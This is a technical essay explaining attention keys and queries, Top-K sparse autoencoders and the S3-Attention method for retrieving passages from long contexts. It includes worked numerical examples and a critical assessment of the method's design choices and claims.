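# Sparse autoencoder features of attention keys and queries as an account of what a language model retrieves from its context

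## What is being explained when a model retrieves something from its context?

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Suppose someone gives it a forty-page contract and asks how long the notice period is. To answer correctly, the model has to use a few words from one page when it reaches the end of the input. It does this through attention. At each place in the text, the model computes a vector called the query, compares it with vectors called keys from earlier places, and brings information forward from the places whose keys match the query.

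Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that rewrite vectors, such as attention keys and queries, as short lists of features, each of which ideally stands for something a person could name. *S3-Attention* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies SAEs to keys and queries and uses the features they share to find the passages of a long text that are relevant to a question. If the shared features also explain why the model attends where it does, they give a readable account of its retrieval. But they might mostly reflect words that the question and the passage have in common. Distinguishing these possibilities requires being precise about what attention computes and what "retrieve" means.

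### From tokens to attention weights

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers, and in large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions. By the middle of the network, the vector at the word "days" may well encode that the word belongs to a notice clause.

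Information moves between positions only in the attention layers, each of which consists of several heads working in parallel. A head has learned matrices that turn the residual stream x at a position into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value:

q = W_Q x,  k = W_K x,  v = W_V x

The attention score between a position i and an earlier position j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, scaled down:

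score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d

Here d is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys. The division comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced this architecture, the transformer. If the components of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so long vectors produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the next step, the softmax, into a region where training barely makes progress. The softmax turns scores into attention weights:

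weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(score(i, m))

The sum runs over every position m up to and including i, because a mask excludes later positions. The weights add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j weight(i, j) v_j, multiplies it by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at i.

In a small example of the softmax with d = 4, the query is (2, 1, 0, 1) and the context has only two positions, A with key (2, 0, 1, 2) and B with key (1, 1, 3, −1). The dot products are 6 and 2, and dividing by √4 gives scores of 3 and 1. Since e³ ≈ 20.1 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, A receives a weight of 20.1/22.8 ≈ 0.88 and B receives 0.12. If B's key changed so that its score also rose to 3, A's weight would fall to 0.50, even though A's own key and score stayed the same. If B stayed as it was and the context gained 999 more positions like it, A would still have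 the highest score, but its weight would be about 0.007. The attention a position receives therefore depends on the rest of the context as well as on how well its key matches the query.

In some recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3, a small learned indexer scores the earlier keys, and the main attention then operates only on the k highest-scoring ones (*AttentionIndex*, 2026). The indexer's selection is therefore part of why such a model attends to a particular position.

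### Where a head looks and what it carries back

In an attention head, queries and keys determine how much weight each earlier token gets, while values and the output matrix determine what information is passed on from those tokens. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable: once an earlier token's weight is set, its effect on the head's output depends only on its own vector. They imagine running a model twice, recording all the attention weights the first time and holding them fixed the second. In the simplified models they studied, which have only attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because all the selection happened in the queries and keys that produced the weights.

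We can know what an attention head retrieves without knowing why it attended to that token, and the reverse. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short text about visiting Aunt Sally that breaks off after a second "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". Their earlier method had already traced the name back to the first "Sally", but they acknowledge that this explains little because it leaves out why the model attended to that token rather than another. An account built from keys and queries addresses why the head attended to "Sally" but leaves out what it retrieved. The key may match because the token is the name of an aunt or uncle, while the head brings back the particular name.

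### Position, and keys that several heads share

The score formula, as written, contains no distance. Two vectors get the same score whether they are three tokens apart or three thousand. Many current models bring distance in with rotary position encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021) and which Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call a core component of modern transformers. Before taking the dot product, the model cuts each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The two rotations partly cancel, so that only the relative distance remains:

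score(i, j) = q_i · R^(j−i) k_j / √d

R is the rotation for a single step. It turns the coordinate pairs at very different speeds, in the standard setting from one radian per token down to about 1/10,000 of a radian. If the query and key both have length 1 in a pair and point the same way, that pair adds 1 to the dot product without rotation. At a distance of three tokens, the fastest pair adds cos 3 ≈ −0.99, while the slowest still adds almost exactly 1. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, examined the language model Gemma 7B and found that its queries and keys are on average much larger in the slow pairs, which they suspect carry meaning. A few heads rely on the fast pairs and attend by position alone, for example always to the previous token. Values do not rotate, but anyone who reads keys and queries before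 the rotation misses part of the score.

Vaswani and colleagues' design gives every attention head its own query, key and value matrices. The model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with the text. Grouped-query attention shrinks this cache by having several query heads share one key head and one value head. The three models that Ma and colleagues tested (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2-7B-Instruct) all use it. Each key in these models is compared with several different queries, so a feature in the key doesn't identify which of the query heads responds to it.

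### Why raw keys and queries are hard to read

In the example above, A's score came from the first and fourth dimensions, which contributed 4 and 2 to the dot product. This explains the score only if these dimensions stand for something, and in general there is no reason why they should. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty as the dot product being a single number that does not show how the two tokens interact.

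A model may also need to match on far more distinctions than an attention head has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues note is often only 64 or 128. Lee and colleagues tested this in a toy model. They trained single attention heads to find the right item in a list by matching two hidden variables, and they controlled how many independent components each variable had. The head kept the components of both variables apart as long as they all fitted into its dimensions. Once they no longer fitted, it packed them into shared dimensions, which is called superposition, and components of one variable interacted with components of the other. Lee and colleagues think the softmax makes this workable, because a little crosstalk does no harm if the right position still gets the highest score. There is good reason to expect superposition in the keys and queries of real language models too, but they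 leave open how often it happens there.

An SAE is meant to undo the packing. Its dictionary has many more entries than the vector has dimensions, and it is trained to rebuild each vector from only a few of them. If training goes well, a key of 128 unlabeled numbers becomes a short list such as "legal deadline, number of days, end of clause". These lists provide a vocabulary for describing keys and queries, but it takes separate evidence to show that a key and a query with entries in common also have a high attention score.

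### Three things "the model retrieved this passage" can mean

In the simplest sense, a model retrieves a passage when some head gives it a high attention weight. This weight can be read directly from the model, but it doesn't show how much information the head moved or where that information originated. If the value vector at the passage is close to zero, even a weight of 0.88 moves almost no information. The residual stream at a token also holds information from other tokens, so a head that attends to a full stop may be collecting the content of the sentence before it. Ma and colleagues write that high attention weights mark tokens as "causally useful" for the next prediction. Barbero and colleagues are more cautious, and note that researchers still debate whether high attention scores imply a meaningful preference.

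In a stronger, causal sense, a model retrieves from a passage if changing the passage, or the model's internal representation of it, changes the answer. Kamath and colleagues made such a change in the Aunt Sally example. They chose the heads that contributed most to carrying the name, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and turned down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token only where those heads compare queries with keys. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to alter many heads at once, and they suspect this is because later heads start attending when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. Removing a single head can therefore leave the answer unchanged, even when that head puts nearly all its weight on the right passage and the model could not answer without the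 passage.

Another criterion is whether the passage is useful to a reader who gets only that passage. The reader can be a person or, as in the main experiments of Ma and colleagues, the same language model, which has to answer from the selected spans instead of the full text. Usefulness is what matters to someone who wants to save memory, but it is indirect evidence about mechanism. A model asked when the Second World War ended may answer from what it learned in training, and a passage that states the year would count as useful even if it had no effect on that answer. Conversely, a misleading passage that causes the model to give a wrong answer has a causal effect but is worse than useless to a reader.

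Ma and colleagues switch between these meanings. They begin their argument for the method with attention weights, which they treat as causal. Their benchmark scores measure usefulness. In an appendix of worked examples, they call the feature activations correlational evidence and explicitly not causal proof, which seems right. Answers from selected passages could score well whether the features track the model's attention closely or not at all.

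### Two comparisons from outside the model

Search engines can pick useful passages without access to the language model, so any claim for key and query features has to be measured against what such methods achieve. The simplest ones match words. BM25, the standard formula, gives a passage points for every word of the question that occurs in it, with more points for rarer words. In the basic version of this weighting, a word that appears in df out of N passages counts log(N/df), so among 1,000 passages a word found in 4 of them counts 5.5 and a word found in 990 counts 0.01. Repeated occurrences in a passage add points with diminishing returns, and a correction keeps long passages from scoring highest just because they are long. BM25 does not account for synonyms, so a clause about "termination" gets no points for the word "quitting" in a question.

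Embedding retrieval can bridge that gap. A separate network, the encoder, turns the question and each passage into vectors, and the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's rank first. Ma and colleagues used a small encoder, bge-small-en-v1.5, on segments of 256 tokens. It selected 100 candidates, and a second network rescored them and kept 40. They object that this kind of encoder learned relevance independently of the model that answers the question, so the two may differ in which passages they treat as relevant.

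Agreement with BM25 is hard to interpret. If features select the passages that word matching would have selected anyway, the selection gives no reason to think they represent anything beyond shared words. But attention heads do use repeated words. When Kamath and colleagues changed the aunt's name to Mary Sue and ended the text on "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" in the query interacted with features for "token after 'Mary'" in the key, and the model continued with "Sue". Independently of this, "name of aunt/uncle" features in the query and key also matched each other in the same heads.

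## How does a Top-K sparse autoencoder turn keys and queries into features?

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a vector into feature activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from those activations as well as it can. For a vector x of d numbers and a dictionary of n features, the Top-K version computes

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here b is a learned offset, roughly the average vector. W_enc has one row per feature, and multiplying it by x − b gives every feature a number, its pre-activation, which is large when the vector points in that feature's direction. TopK keeps the k largest of these numbers as activations and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies the direction of each remaining feature (a column of W_dec) by its activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset to reduce the squared reconstruction error:

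loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The loss has no term for meaning or attention, so any interpretable features arise because they happen to reconstruct the vectors efficiently.

### Encoding one key and one query by hand

In the earlier attention example, key A was (2, 0, 1, 2) and the query was (2, 1, 0, 1). Suppose an SAE has six features, k = 2, an offset of zero, and encoder rows equal to the decoder directions. The pre-activations are then plain dot products:

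| Feature | Direction | Key A | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, 0, −0.8) | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 6 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | −1.2 | −0.4 |

The autoencoder keeps features 1 and 2 for key A. The decoder returns 2.8 × (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) + 1 × (0, 0, 1, 0) = (2.24, 0, 1, 1.68), and the squared error is 0.24² + 0.32² = 0.16. For the query, the autoencoder keeps features 1 and 3, and the squared error is also 0.16. The key and query share feature 1, and S³-Attention scores the positions in a text by such shared feature numbers.

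### Why keep exactly k features?

Earlier SAEs limited the number of active features indirectly, by adding to the loss a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty also shrinks activations that should be large, and finding the setting that yields, say, 50 active features per vector takes trial and error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with the Top-K rule, which they took from a 2013 design by Makhzani and Frey. With the same number of active features, their SAEs rebuilt vectors more accurately than the penalized ones. They trained the largest, which had 16 million features, on GPT-4's residual stream vectors for 40 billion tokens.

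Large dictionaries tend to have many dead features, which stop activating during training. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) vary Top-K in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by setting the budget for a whole batch of vectors, so that a complicated vector can use more features than a simple one. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) keeps the budget per vector but ranks pre-activations by absolute size. Under that rule, key A above would keep feature 6, at −1.2, instead of feature 2, unless a further step removed negative values. Ma and colleagues prefer a fixed number of features per token because it limits how fast their index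 of feature numbers grows.

### Residual stream or keys?

An SAE can only find features of the vectors it is given. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per position, and its features can stand for anything the model represents there, whether or not any attention head uses it for matching. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides ready-made Top-K SAEs for this model. Since queries and keys are both projections of the residual stream, one dictionary of residual-stream features can describe both sides of a match. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) passes each feature's decoder direction through the next layer's query and key matrices, which gives the feature separate strengths as a query and as a key. A feature for "the text asks for a date" could matter a lot in queries and hardly at all in keys.

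Training on keys restricts the features to information that at least one head can match on. Each of the eight key heads in a Llama-3.1-8B layer has 128 dimensions, 1,024 in total, so the key projection discards at least 3,072 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. Training on keys therefore brings the features closer to the attention computation, but it also makes them harder to apply to queries, which are computed with a different matrix.

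The next choice is how to treat the heads. An SAE trained on a single head gives features that describe what that head can match on, but covering every key head in the model would take 256 SAEs. An SAE trained on all eight heads of a layer side by side can use one feature for a pattern that several heads share, but a match no longer shows which head is involved. Running the same small SAE over each head in turn uses fewer weights, but the 17th number in one head's vector is unrelated to the 17th number in another's, so the same feature may stand for different things in different heads.

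### Before or after the rotation?

Suppose the same word occurs at positions 100 and 103, with identical keys before the rotary encoding. After the encoding, the fastest-rotating pair of key dimensions points in nearly opposite directions at the two positions. An SAE trained on rotated keys would have to use separate features for the same content at different angles.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *CSR*, ran into this problem when they used a dictionary to shrink the KV cache. They took keys from layer 25 of a Llama model, split them into eight groups by position, and plotted them in two dimensions. The groups were thoroughly mixed before the rotation, but the rotated keys varied with position, so they built their dictionary on unrotated keys. Unlike an SAE's encoder, theirs picks the direction that best fits the key, subtracts that part, and repeats this on the remainder, taking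 eight steps per vector during training. They rebuild a full key from the stored list before computing attention.

Most other work on compressing or searching keys also favors using them before rotation. *SALS* (2025) found that the rotation increases the variance of keys and makes them harder to approximate with fewer dimensions. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses unrotated queries and keys to estimate which tokens matter, because the fast pairs degrade matching over long distances. But in *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026), grouping keys before or after rotation gave similar accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B. That model rotates only 64 of the 256 numbers in each key, so the rotation changes less of each key.

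Ma and colleagues define their keys as the direct output of the key matrix, before the rotation that encodes position. This is sensible for finding features of content, but an SAE trained on these keys can't detect heads that attend by position alone.

### How Ma and colleagues trained their SAEs

For each model, Ma and colleagues trained SAEs on four layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, they used layers 0, 12, 16 and 29. The SAEs do not capture matching in other layers, such as layer 20, unless it resembles the matching in one of these four. At layer 0, no attention has taken place yet, so an unrotated key depends only on the token itself. Layer 0 features can therefore sort tokens by type or spelling but cannot reflect the surrounding sentence.

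Ma and colleagues trained the SAEs on Wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, to keep their test documents out of training. They ran 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 123 million tokens. The training split has only about 2.1 million words, perhaps 2.5 million tokens for Llama, so training covered the same text roughly 50 times. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation, which is about four passes through this split.

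Repetition gives training more chances to fit the keys it has but adds no new contexts. If a legal term or a programming construct never appears in those articles, it is unlikely to get a feature of its own. Zhang and colleagues' plots are somewhat reassuring because keys from different prompts covered nearly the same region. However, their prompts also came from a Wikitext dataset, and two-dimensional plots hide most of the detail that a large dictionary is meant to capture. Zhang and colleagues also added a part to their dictionary for each new prompt to capture what the shared part missed.

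The two remaining settings are k = 128 and an expansion factor of 128, meaning 128 features for every number in the input. What they amount to depends on whether the input is one key head or all eight, and the description Ma and colleagues give leaves this open:

| | One key head | Eight key heads together |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the input | 128 | 1,024 |
| Features in the dictionary | 16,384 | 131,072 |
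| Active features per input number | 1 | 1/8 |
| Weights in encoder and decoder | about 4 million | about 268 million |

Ma and colleagues call their SAEs lightweight, which fits 4 million weights better than 268 million. At the larger size, the four SAEs would have more than a billion weights in total, about an eighth as many as the language model they are meant to index. But the paper's pseudocode passes a layer's keys to a single encoder with no reference to heads, which suggests the larger size.

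The difference affects whether the features are usefully sparse. With one head as input, each key of 128 numbers becomes a list of 128 active features. These are only 0.8% of the dictionary, but 128 independent directions can rebuild any vector of 128 numbers exactly if their weights can take either sign. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the size of the input, and their other quality measures got worse in that range. When they tried k = 512 on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 numbers, many features were active most of the time. Training at such a high k puts little pressure on the SAE to find features that stand for anything. With eight heads as input, k is an eighth of the input size, so this is much less of a concern.

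Low reconstruction error does not guarantee meaningful features when k is very small, either. Gao and colleagues note that with an unlimited dictionary, k = 1 would give perfect reconstruction by assigning a separate feature to every possible vector.

### One dictionary for two kinds of vector

Ma and colleagues train each SAE on keys only and then use it to encode queries as well. They call this a shared codebook. It allows queries and keys to be matched by feature number, because feature 713 is the same entry in the list for both. If keys and queries had separately trained SAEs, their feature numbers would be unrelated.

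The first difficulty is that an encoder built for keys cannot take the queries as they are. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only eight key heads, so the queries at each position contain 4,096 numbers and the keys contain 1,024. Averaging the four queries that share a key head would make them fit, but if one head's query is (2, 0) and another's is (−2, 0), the two cancel and both preferences are lost. Encoding each query separately and combining the results would preserve them. *Full Attention Strikes Back* does something similar outside the SAE setting. Each query head selects its own tokens, and the shared key head keeps every token that any of its query heads selected. Ma and colleagues do not specify which solution they use, so it is unclear whether their query features describe individual heads or a mixture.

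A second difficulty would remain even with one query head per key head. Attention scores depend only on the dot products of queries and keys, and many different pairs of vectors give the same dot products. Suppose a model multiplied the first and fourth numbers of every key by 4 and divided the same numbers of every query by 4. Key A would become (8, 0, 1, 8) and the query (0.5, 1, 0, 0.25). Their dot product would still be 6, and all other dot products would also stay the same, so the model would behave exactly as before. (If rotary encoding pairs these two numbers, this holds after the rotation as well.) But with the six features in the table above, the key would still be {1, 2} while the query would now be {3, 5}, so they would no longer share a feature.

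Real models need not be this lopsided. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that the same slow-turning pairs were large in both queries and keys. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that queries and keys have different statistics, but they defend the shared codebook by the quality of the answers it leads to. A more direct check would be to measure how accurately an SAE trained on keys rebuilds queries. If the error were much larger than for keys, many of the query's feature numbers would be poor descriptions of the query, even if the retrieved passages were useful.

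### A few very large numbers

The squared error weights all numbers in a key equally, so the numbers that vary most contribute most to it. If 127 numbers in a key typically differ from their averages by 1 and one differs by 10, that number accounts for 100 of the 227 units of squared error that the features have to explain, or 44%. Top-K reinforces this, because features aligned with large numbers also get large pre-activations and are selected among the k.

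*Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) found that in every model it examined with rotary encoding, keys and queries have very large values concentrated in particular dimensions, while value vectors do not. These large values appeared in GPT-NeoX, which uses rotary encoding, but not in GPT-Neo, which does not. Barbero and colleagues also found that value vectors differ from keys and queries in Gemma 7B, where the sizes of value vectors show no clear pattern.

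Whether this harms an SAE depends on whether the large numbers vary from token to token. If a number is always close to 10, the offset b absorbs it and no feature has to represent it. Such an offset can matter a lot in other methods. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* reports that grouping keys by similarity on the model Nemotron produced badly unbalanced groups unless the average was subtracted first. Large numbers that vary from token to token take up features. Zhang and colleagues handled outliers in a separate part of their dictionary. Gao and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 before encoding it, which keeps unusually long vectors from dominating but doesn't correct for unusually large dimensions. Ma and colleagues list no step for either problem in their training settings.

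Discarding these dimensions would be a mistake. When the *Massive Values* experiments disrupted them, the models became much worse at predicting text, and their output became less varied. A dimension that is large in both the query and the key contributes heavily to the attention score, so an SAE may be right to devote features to it. But the reconstruction loss cannot distinguish such a dimension from one that is large in keys but close to zero in every query, and therefore has almost no effect on attention. Training dictionaries to rebuild attention patterns is an attempt to avoid this problem.

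### Would a second training run find the same features?

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed. If a second seed produced quite different features, it would be harder to argue that either set shows what the model itself matches on.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seeds and paired their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a plausible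 label does not show that a feature would reappear with another seed.

Agreement between runs fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or raised k, and rose when they trained for longer. Top-K SAEs agreed less than SAEs with the older penalty, even at equal sparsity. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar decline with size. With 512 features and k = 32, 91.8% of features had a match in another run, compared with 87.0% with 4,096 features and 54.5% with 32,768 features and k = 64. The S³-Attention SAEs use Top-K, a large k and a large dictionary, which all suggest low agreement. Their long training might raise it, but that training repeated the same articles, whereas Paulo and Belrose used new text.

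More recent results are less discouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-K SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Those that almost never reappeared had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. Together they still covered much the same region of the space in every run, which suggests that the SAEs divided that region differently.

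The unstable features also activated less often and tended to respond to surface forms such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations of unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. This matters for matching by shared features because a rare fragment that occurs in both the question and the passage could produce a match. The match might be real, in that both vectors contain the fragment, but the feature that records it could be specific to one training run.

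None of these measurements used keys or queries, so the agreement between two S³-Attention codebooks could be higher or lower. Codebooks from different runs would need to select the same passages and, for an explanation of the model, select them through the same features. The feature numbers can differ between runs, because one SAE encodes both the question and the text. Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that more stable dictionaries are possible. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates, started new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often, and after brief further training got almost the same reconstruction quality as before. The same procedure could be applied to keys, but it would require training several SAEs per layer instead of one.

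## How are the features of a question matched to positions in a text?

S³-Attention works like a search engine for a single document. While the model reads the text, S³-Attention indexes the features in the model's keys. It then looks up the question's features in this index and gives the model the best-matching excerpts to read again. Ma and colleagues designed it for texts whose KV cache would take up too much memory on the graphics processor (GPU), so they keep the index in the computer's ordinary memory.

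### Building the index

To answer the question about the notice period, the model reads the forty-page contract in chunks. Ma and colleagues list a chunk size of 2,048 tokens in their settings, though they also mention 4,096. In each of the four layers that have an SAE, S³-Attention encodes the key at every position, finds the 128 most active features, and adds the position to each of those features' lists. For example, if the key at position 18,204 activates feature 713 in layer 12, then 18,204 joins that feature's list. Together, the lists form an inverted index. It stores positions but not activations, so a feature that barely makes the top 128 counts as much as the strongest one.

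S³-Attention deletes a chunk's keys and values from the GPU after indexing it, so the GPU memory it needs depends on the length of a chunk, not the length of the text. The index does grow with the text. For 128K tokens (131,072), four layers and 128 features per layer, it has about 67 million entries, which take up 256 MiB at four bytes each. The full KV cache of Llama-3.1-8B for the same text would take up 16 GiB at 16-bit precision, 64 times as much. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype stores the lists in an inefficient format, so its index takes up more space than calculated here. They also acknowledge that the prototype can take longer to answer than a model that reads the whole text.

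### Scoring each position

Next, the model reads the question on its own, without the contract. The same SAEs turn its queries into features, this time with their activations. Each position t in the contract then gets a score:

S(t) = Σ_ℓ Σ_f a_ℓ(f) · IDF_ℓ(f)

Here ℓ runs over the four layers, f runs over the features that the question and position t share in that layer, and a is the feature's activation in the query. IDF stands for inverse document frequency, and it gives rare features more weight:

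IDF(f) = 1 / (log(1 + freq(f)) + 1)

A feature's frequency is the number of positions on its list, and the logarithm is natural. The score excludes features with more than 5,000 occurrences.

Suppose the question has three active features in one layer:

| Feature | Activation in the query | Positions in the text | IDF | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 0.126 | 0.25 |
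| 2 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.383 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.591 | 0.30 |

A position that has only feature 1 scores 0.25, and a position that has features 2 and 3 scores 0.68. Feature 1 is the strongest in the question, but it contributes the least because it occurs often. Feature 1 might stand for legal language in general, while feature 2 might stand for notice periods.

A frequency of 1,000 is ordinary. In a text of 128,000 tokens, each position activates 128 features, so the average frequency is 1,000 for a dictionary of 16,384 features and 125 for a dictionary of 131,072.

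The weight that BM25 gives to words, log(N/df), also falls as they become more common, but along a different curve. For a text of 128,000 tokens, with each position counted as a passage, the weights relative to a feature that occurs only once are:

| Positions with the feature | 1 | 4 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S³-Attention | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| log(N/df) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

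S³-Attention thus gives the highest possible weight to a feature that occurs once, much less to one that occurs a few times, and nearly equal weights to common and very common features. This is risky because the rarer features of an SAE are more likely to be quirks of one training run.

The cut-off of 5,000 occurrences is also less useful in short texts. In a text of 128,000 tokens, it removes features that are active at more than 3.9% of positions. One dataset in the benchmark has texts of 2,113 tokens on average, and in a text of that length the cut-off removes no features. The IDF formula only partly compensates for this, because it does not include the length of the text. In a text of 2,000 tokens, it gives a feature that is active at half of all positions 21% of the weight of a feature that occurs once, whereas log(N/df) would give it 9%.

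Common features matter because a question has many features. If each token of a 20-token question contributes its own 128 features, the question can have up to 2,560 per layer. With a dictionary of 16,384 equally common features, an unrelated position would share about 20 of its 128 features with the question by chance, compared with 2.5 for a dictionary of 131,072. Nearly every position then gets a score above zero, and the ranking depends on the weights. The score also adds up the four layers without rescaling them, so a layer whose queries tend to have larger activations influences it more.

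### The parallel with searching for words

Search engines have long used inverted indexes for words, and Ma and colleagues draw the comparison themselves:

| Searching by words | Searching by features |
|---|---|
| A word | An SAE feature in one layer |
| The list of places where the word occurs | The list of positions whose keys have the feature |
| The words of the question | The features of the question's queries |
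| Leaving out very common words, such as "the" | Leaving out features with more than 5,000 occurrences |
| One entry per position | 512 entries per position |

Matching features could work better than matching words because features can depend on meaning. "Termination" and "quitting" could share a feature, and "notice" in a notice period could have different features from "notice" on a notice board. This is possible only in the deeper layers. In layer 0, keys depend on the token alone, so the quarter of the index that comes from that layer is essentially a word index, plus links between tokens whose keys happen to be similar.

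### From scores to excerpts

The scores can vary sharply between adjacent tokens, so S³-Attention smooths them by combining each score with its neighbors' scores. The window is 8 tokens wide for question answering and 48 for summarization. If smoothing is a plain average, the position with features 2 and 3 drops from 0.68 to 0.085 when all the other scores in its window of 8 are zero, while three adjacent positions with only feature 1 reach 0.095. A cluster of weak matches can therefore outrank a single strong one, which partly undoes the preference for rare features.

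S³-Attention then picks up to 40 peaks of the smoothed curve. Non-maximum suppression drops any peak that is too close to a higher one, so that the selection is not just 40 neighboring tokens. Around each remaining peak, S³-Attention takes an excerpt that extends 64 tokens on either side. Because this radius is fixed, excerpts can vary in length only where they overlap or reach the edge of the text, and they can easily be cut off mid-sentence, although Ma and colleagues describe them as varying in length and ending at natural boundaries in the text.

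Forty excerpts of 129 tokens total 5,160 tokens if none overlap. Ma and colleagues give the approximate size of a selection as 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, so either the excerpts overlap a great deal or a further step shortens them.

Finally, the model receives the original words of the excerpts, followed by the question, and generates an answer with its ordinary attention. The features affect the answer only through the choice of excerpts. If the model finds the notice period in an excerpt, it does so with new keys and queries that have not been processed by an SAE.

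Ma and colleagues call the version described so far S³-Pure. With each of the three models, it led to worse answers on average than BM25. They also tested S³-Hybrid, which adds the passages that BM25 selects and the first and last tokens of the text. BM25 is meant to find rare names and random identification numbers, which the SAE may not represent well. The first and last tokens are meant to counter language models' tendency to overlook information in the middle of a long input, although adding text from the edges is an odd way to do that. A more obvious benefit is that openings and endings often contain titles, definitions and conclusions.

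S³-Hybrid takes the union of the three selections, so the features can add passages to the BM25 selection but never remove any. A good answer from the hybrid therefore does not show that the features found the relevant passage.

### A bound on information, and its withdrawal

Why should text that shares features with the question help to answer it? The main text of the S³-Attention paper offers an argument from information theory:

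I(Y; Ĉ | Q) ≥ E[Σ_t Σ_f w_f] + const

Y is the answer, Q the question and Ĉ the selected text. The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the selected text reduces uncertainty about the answer when the question is already known. On the right, t runs over the selected positions, f runs over the features each position shares with the question, and w_f is the weight of feature f. If the bound held with a useful constant, a high total score would guarantee informative text. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues withdraw the bound and call the score a heuristic.

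They were right to withdraw it. The derivation assumed that every feature stands for an independent concept and that each feature of the question carries some information about the answer. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit of information, but the sum on the right grows with every matching position. If the contract contains the same clause twice, selecting both copies doubles the sum without adding any information. The inequality can hold only if the constant is so far below zero that the right side is negative for most selections. A negative lower bound is uninformative, because mutual information is never negative.

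### Reading each chunk without the earlier ones

Deleting the keys and values of each chunk saves memory, but it also changes the keys of later chunks. Suppose page 2 of the contract defines "the Company" as the tenant, and page 30 says that the Company must give ninety days' notice. If the model can still attend to page 2 when it reads page 30, the keys on page 30 can reflect that the Company is the tenant. If page 2 was in an earlier chunk whose keys and values have been deleted, they cannot. A question about the tenant's notice period could still match page 30 on "notice" but would be less likely to match on "tenant".

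Ma and colleagues compared chunked reading with a single full pass at 128,000 tokens. The relative error of the keys was 0.160 for the smallest chunks, 0.078 for chunks of 1,024 tokens, 0.007 for 2,048 and 0.000 for 4,096. They also compared the active features using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index rose from 0.960 to 1.000 as the chunks grew. For lists of 128 features, 0.960 means that about 125 are the same. The selected positions were identical, with an intersection over union (IoU, another name for the Jaccard index) of 1.0.

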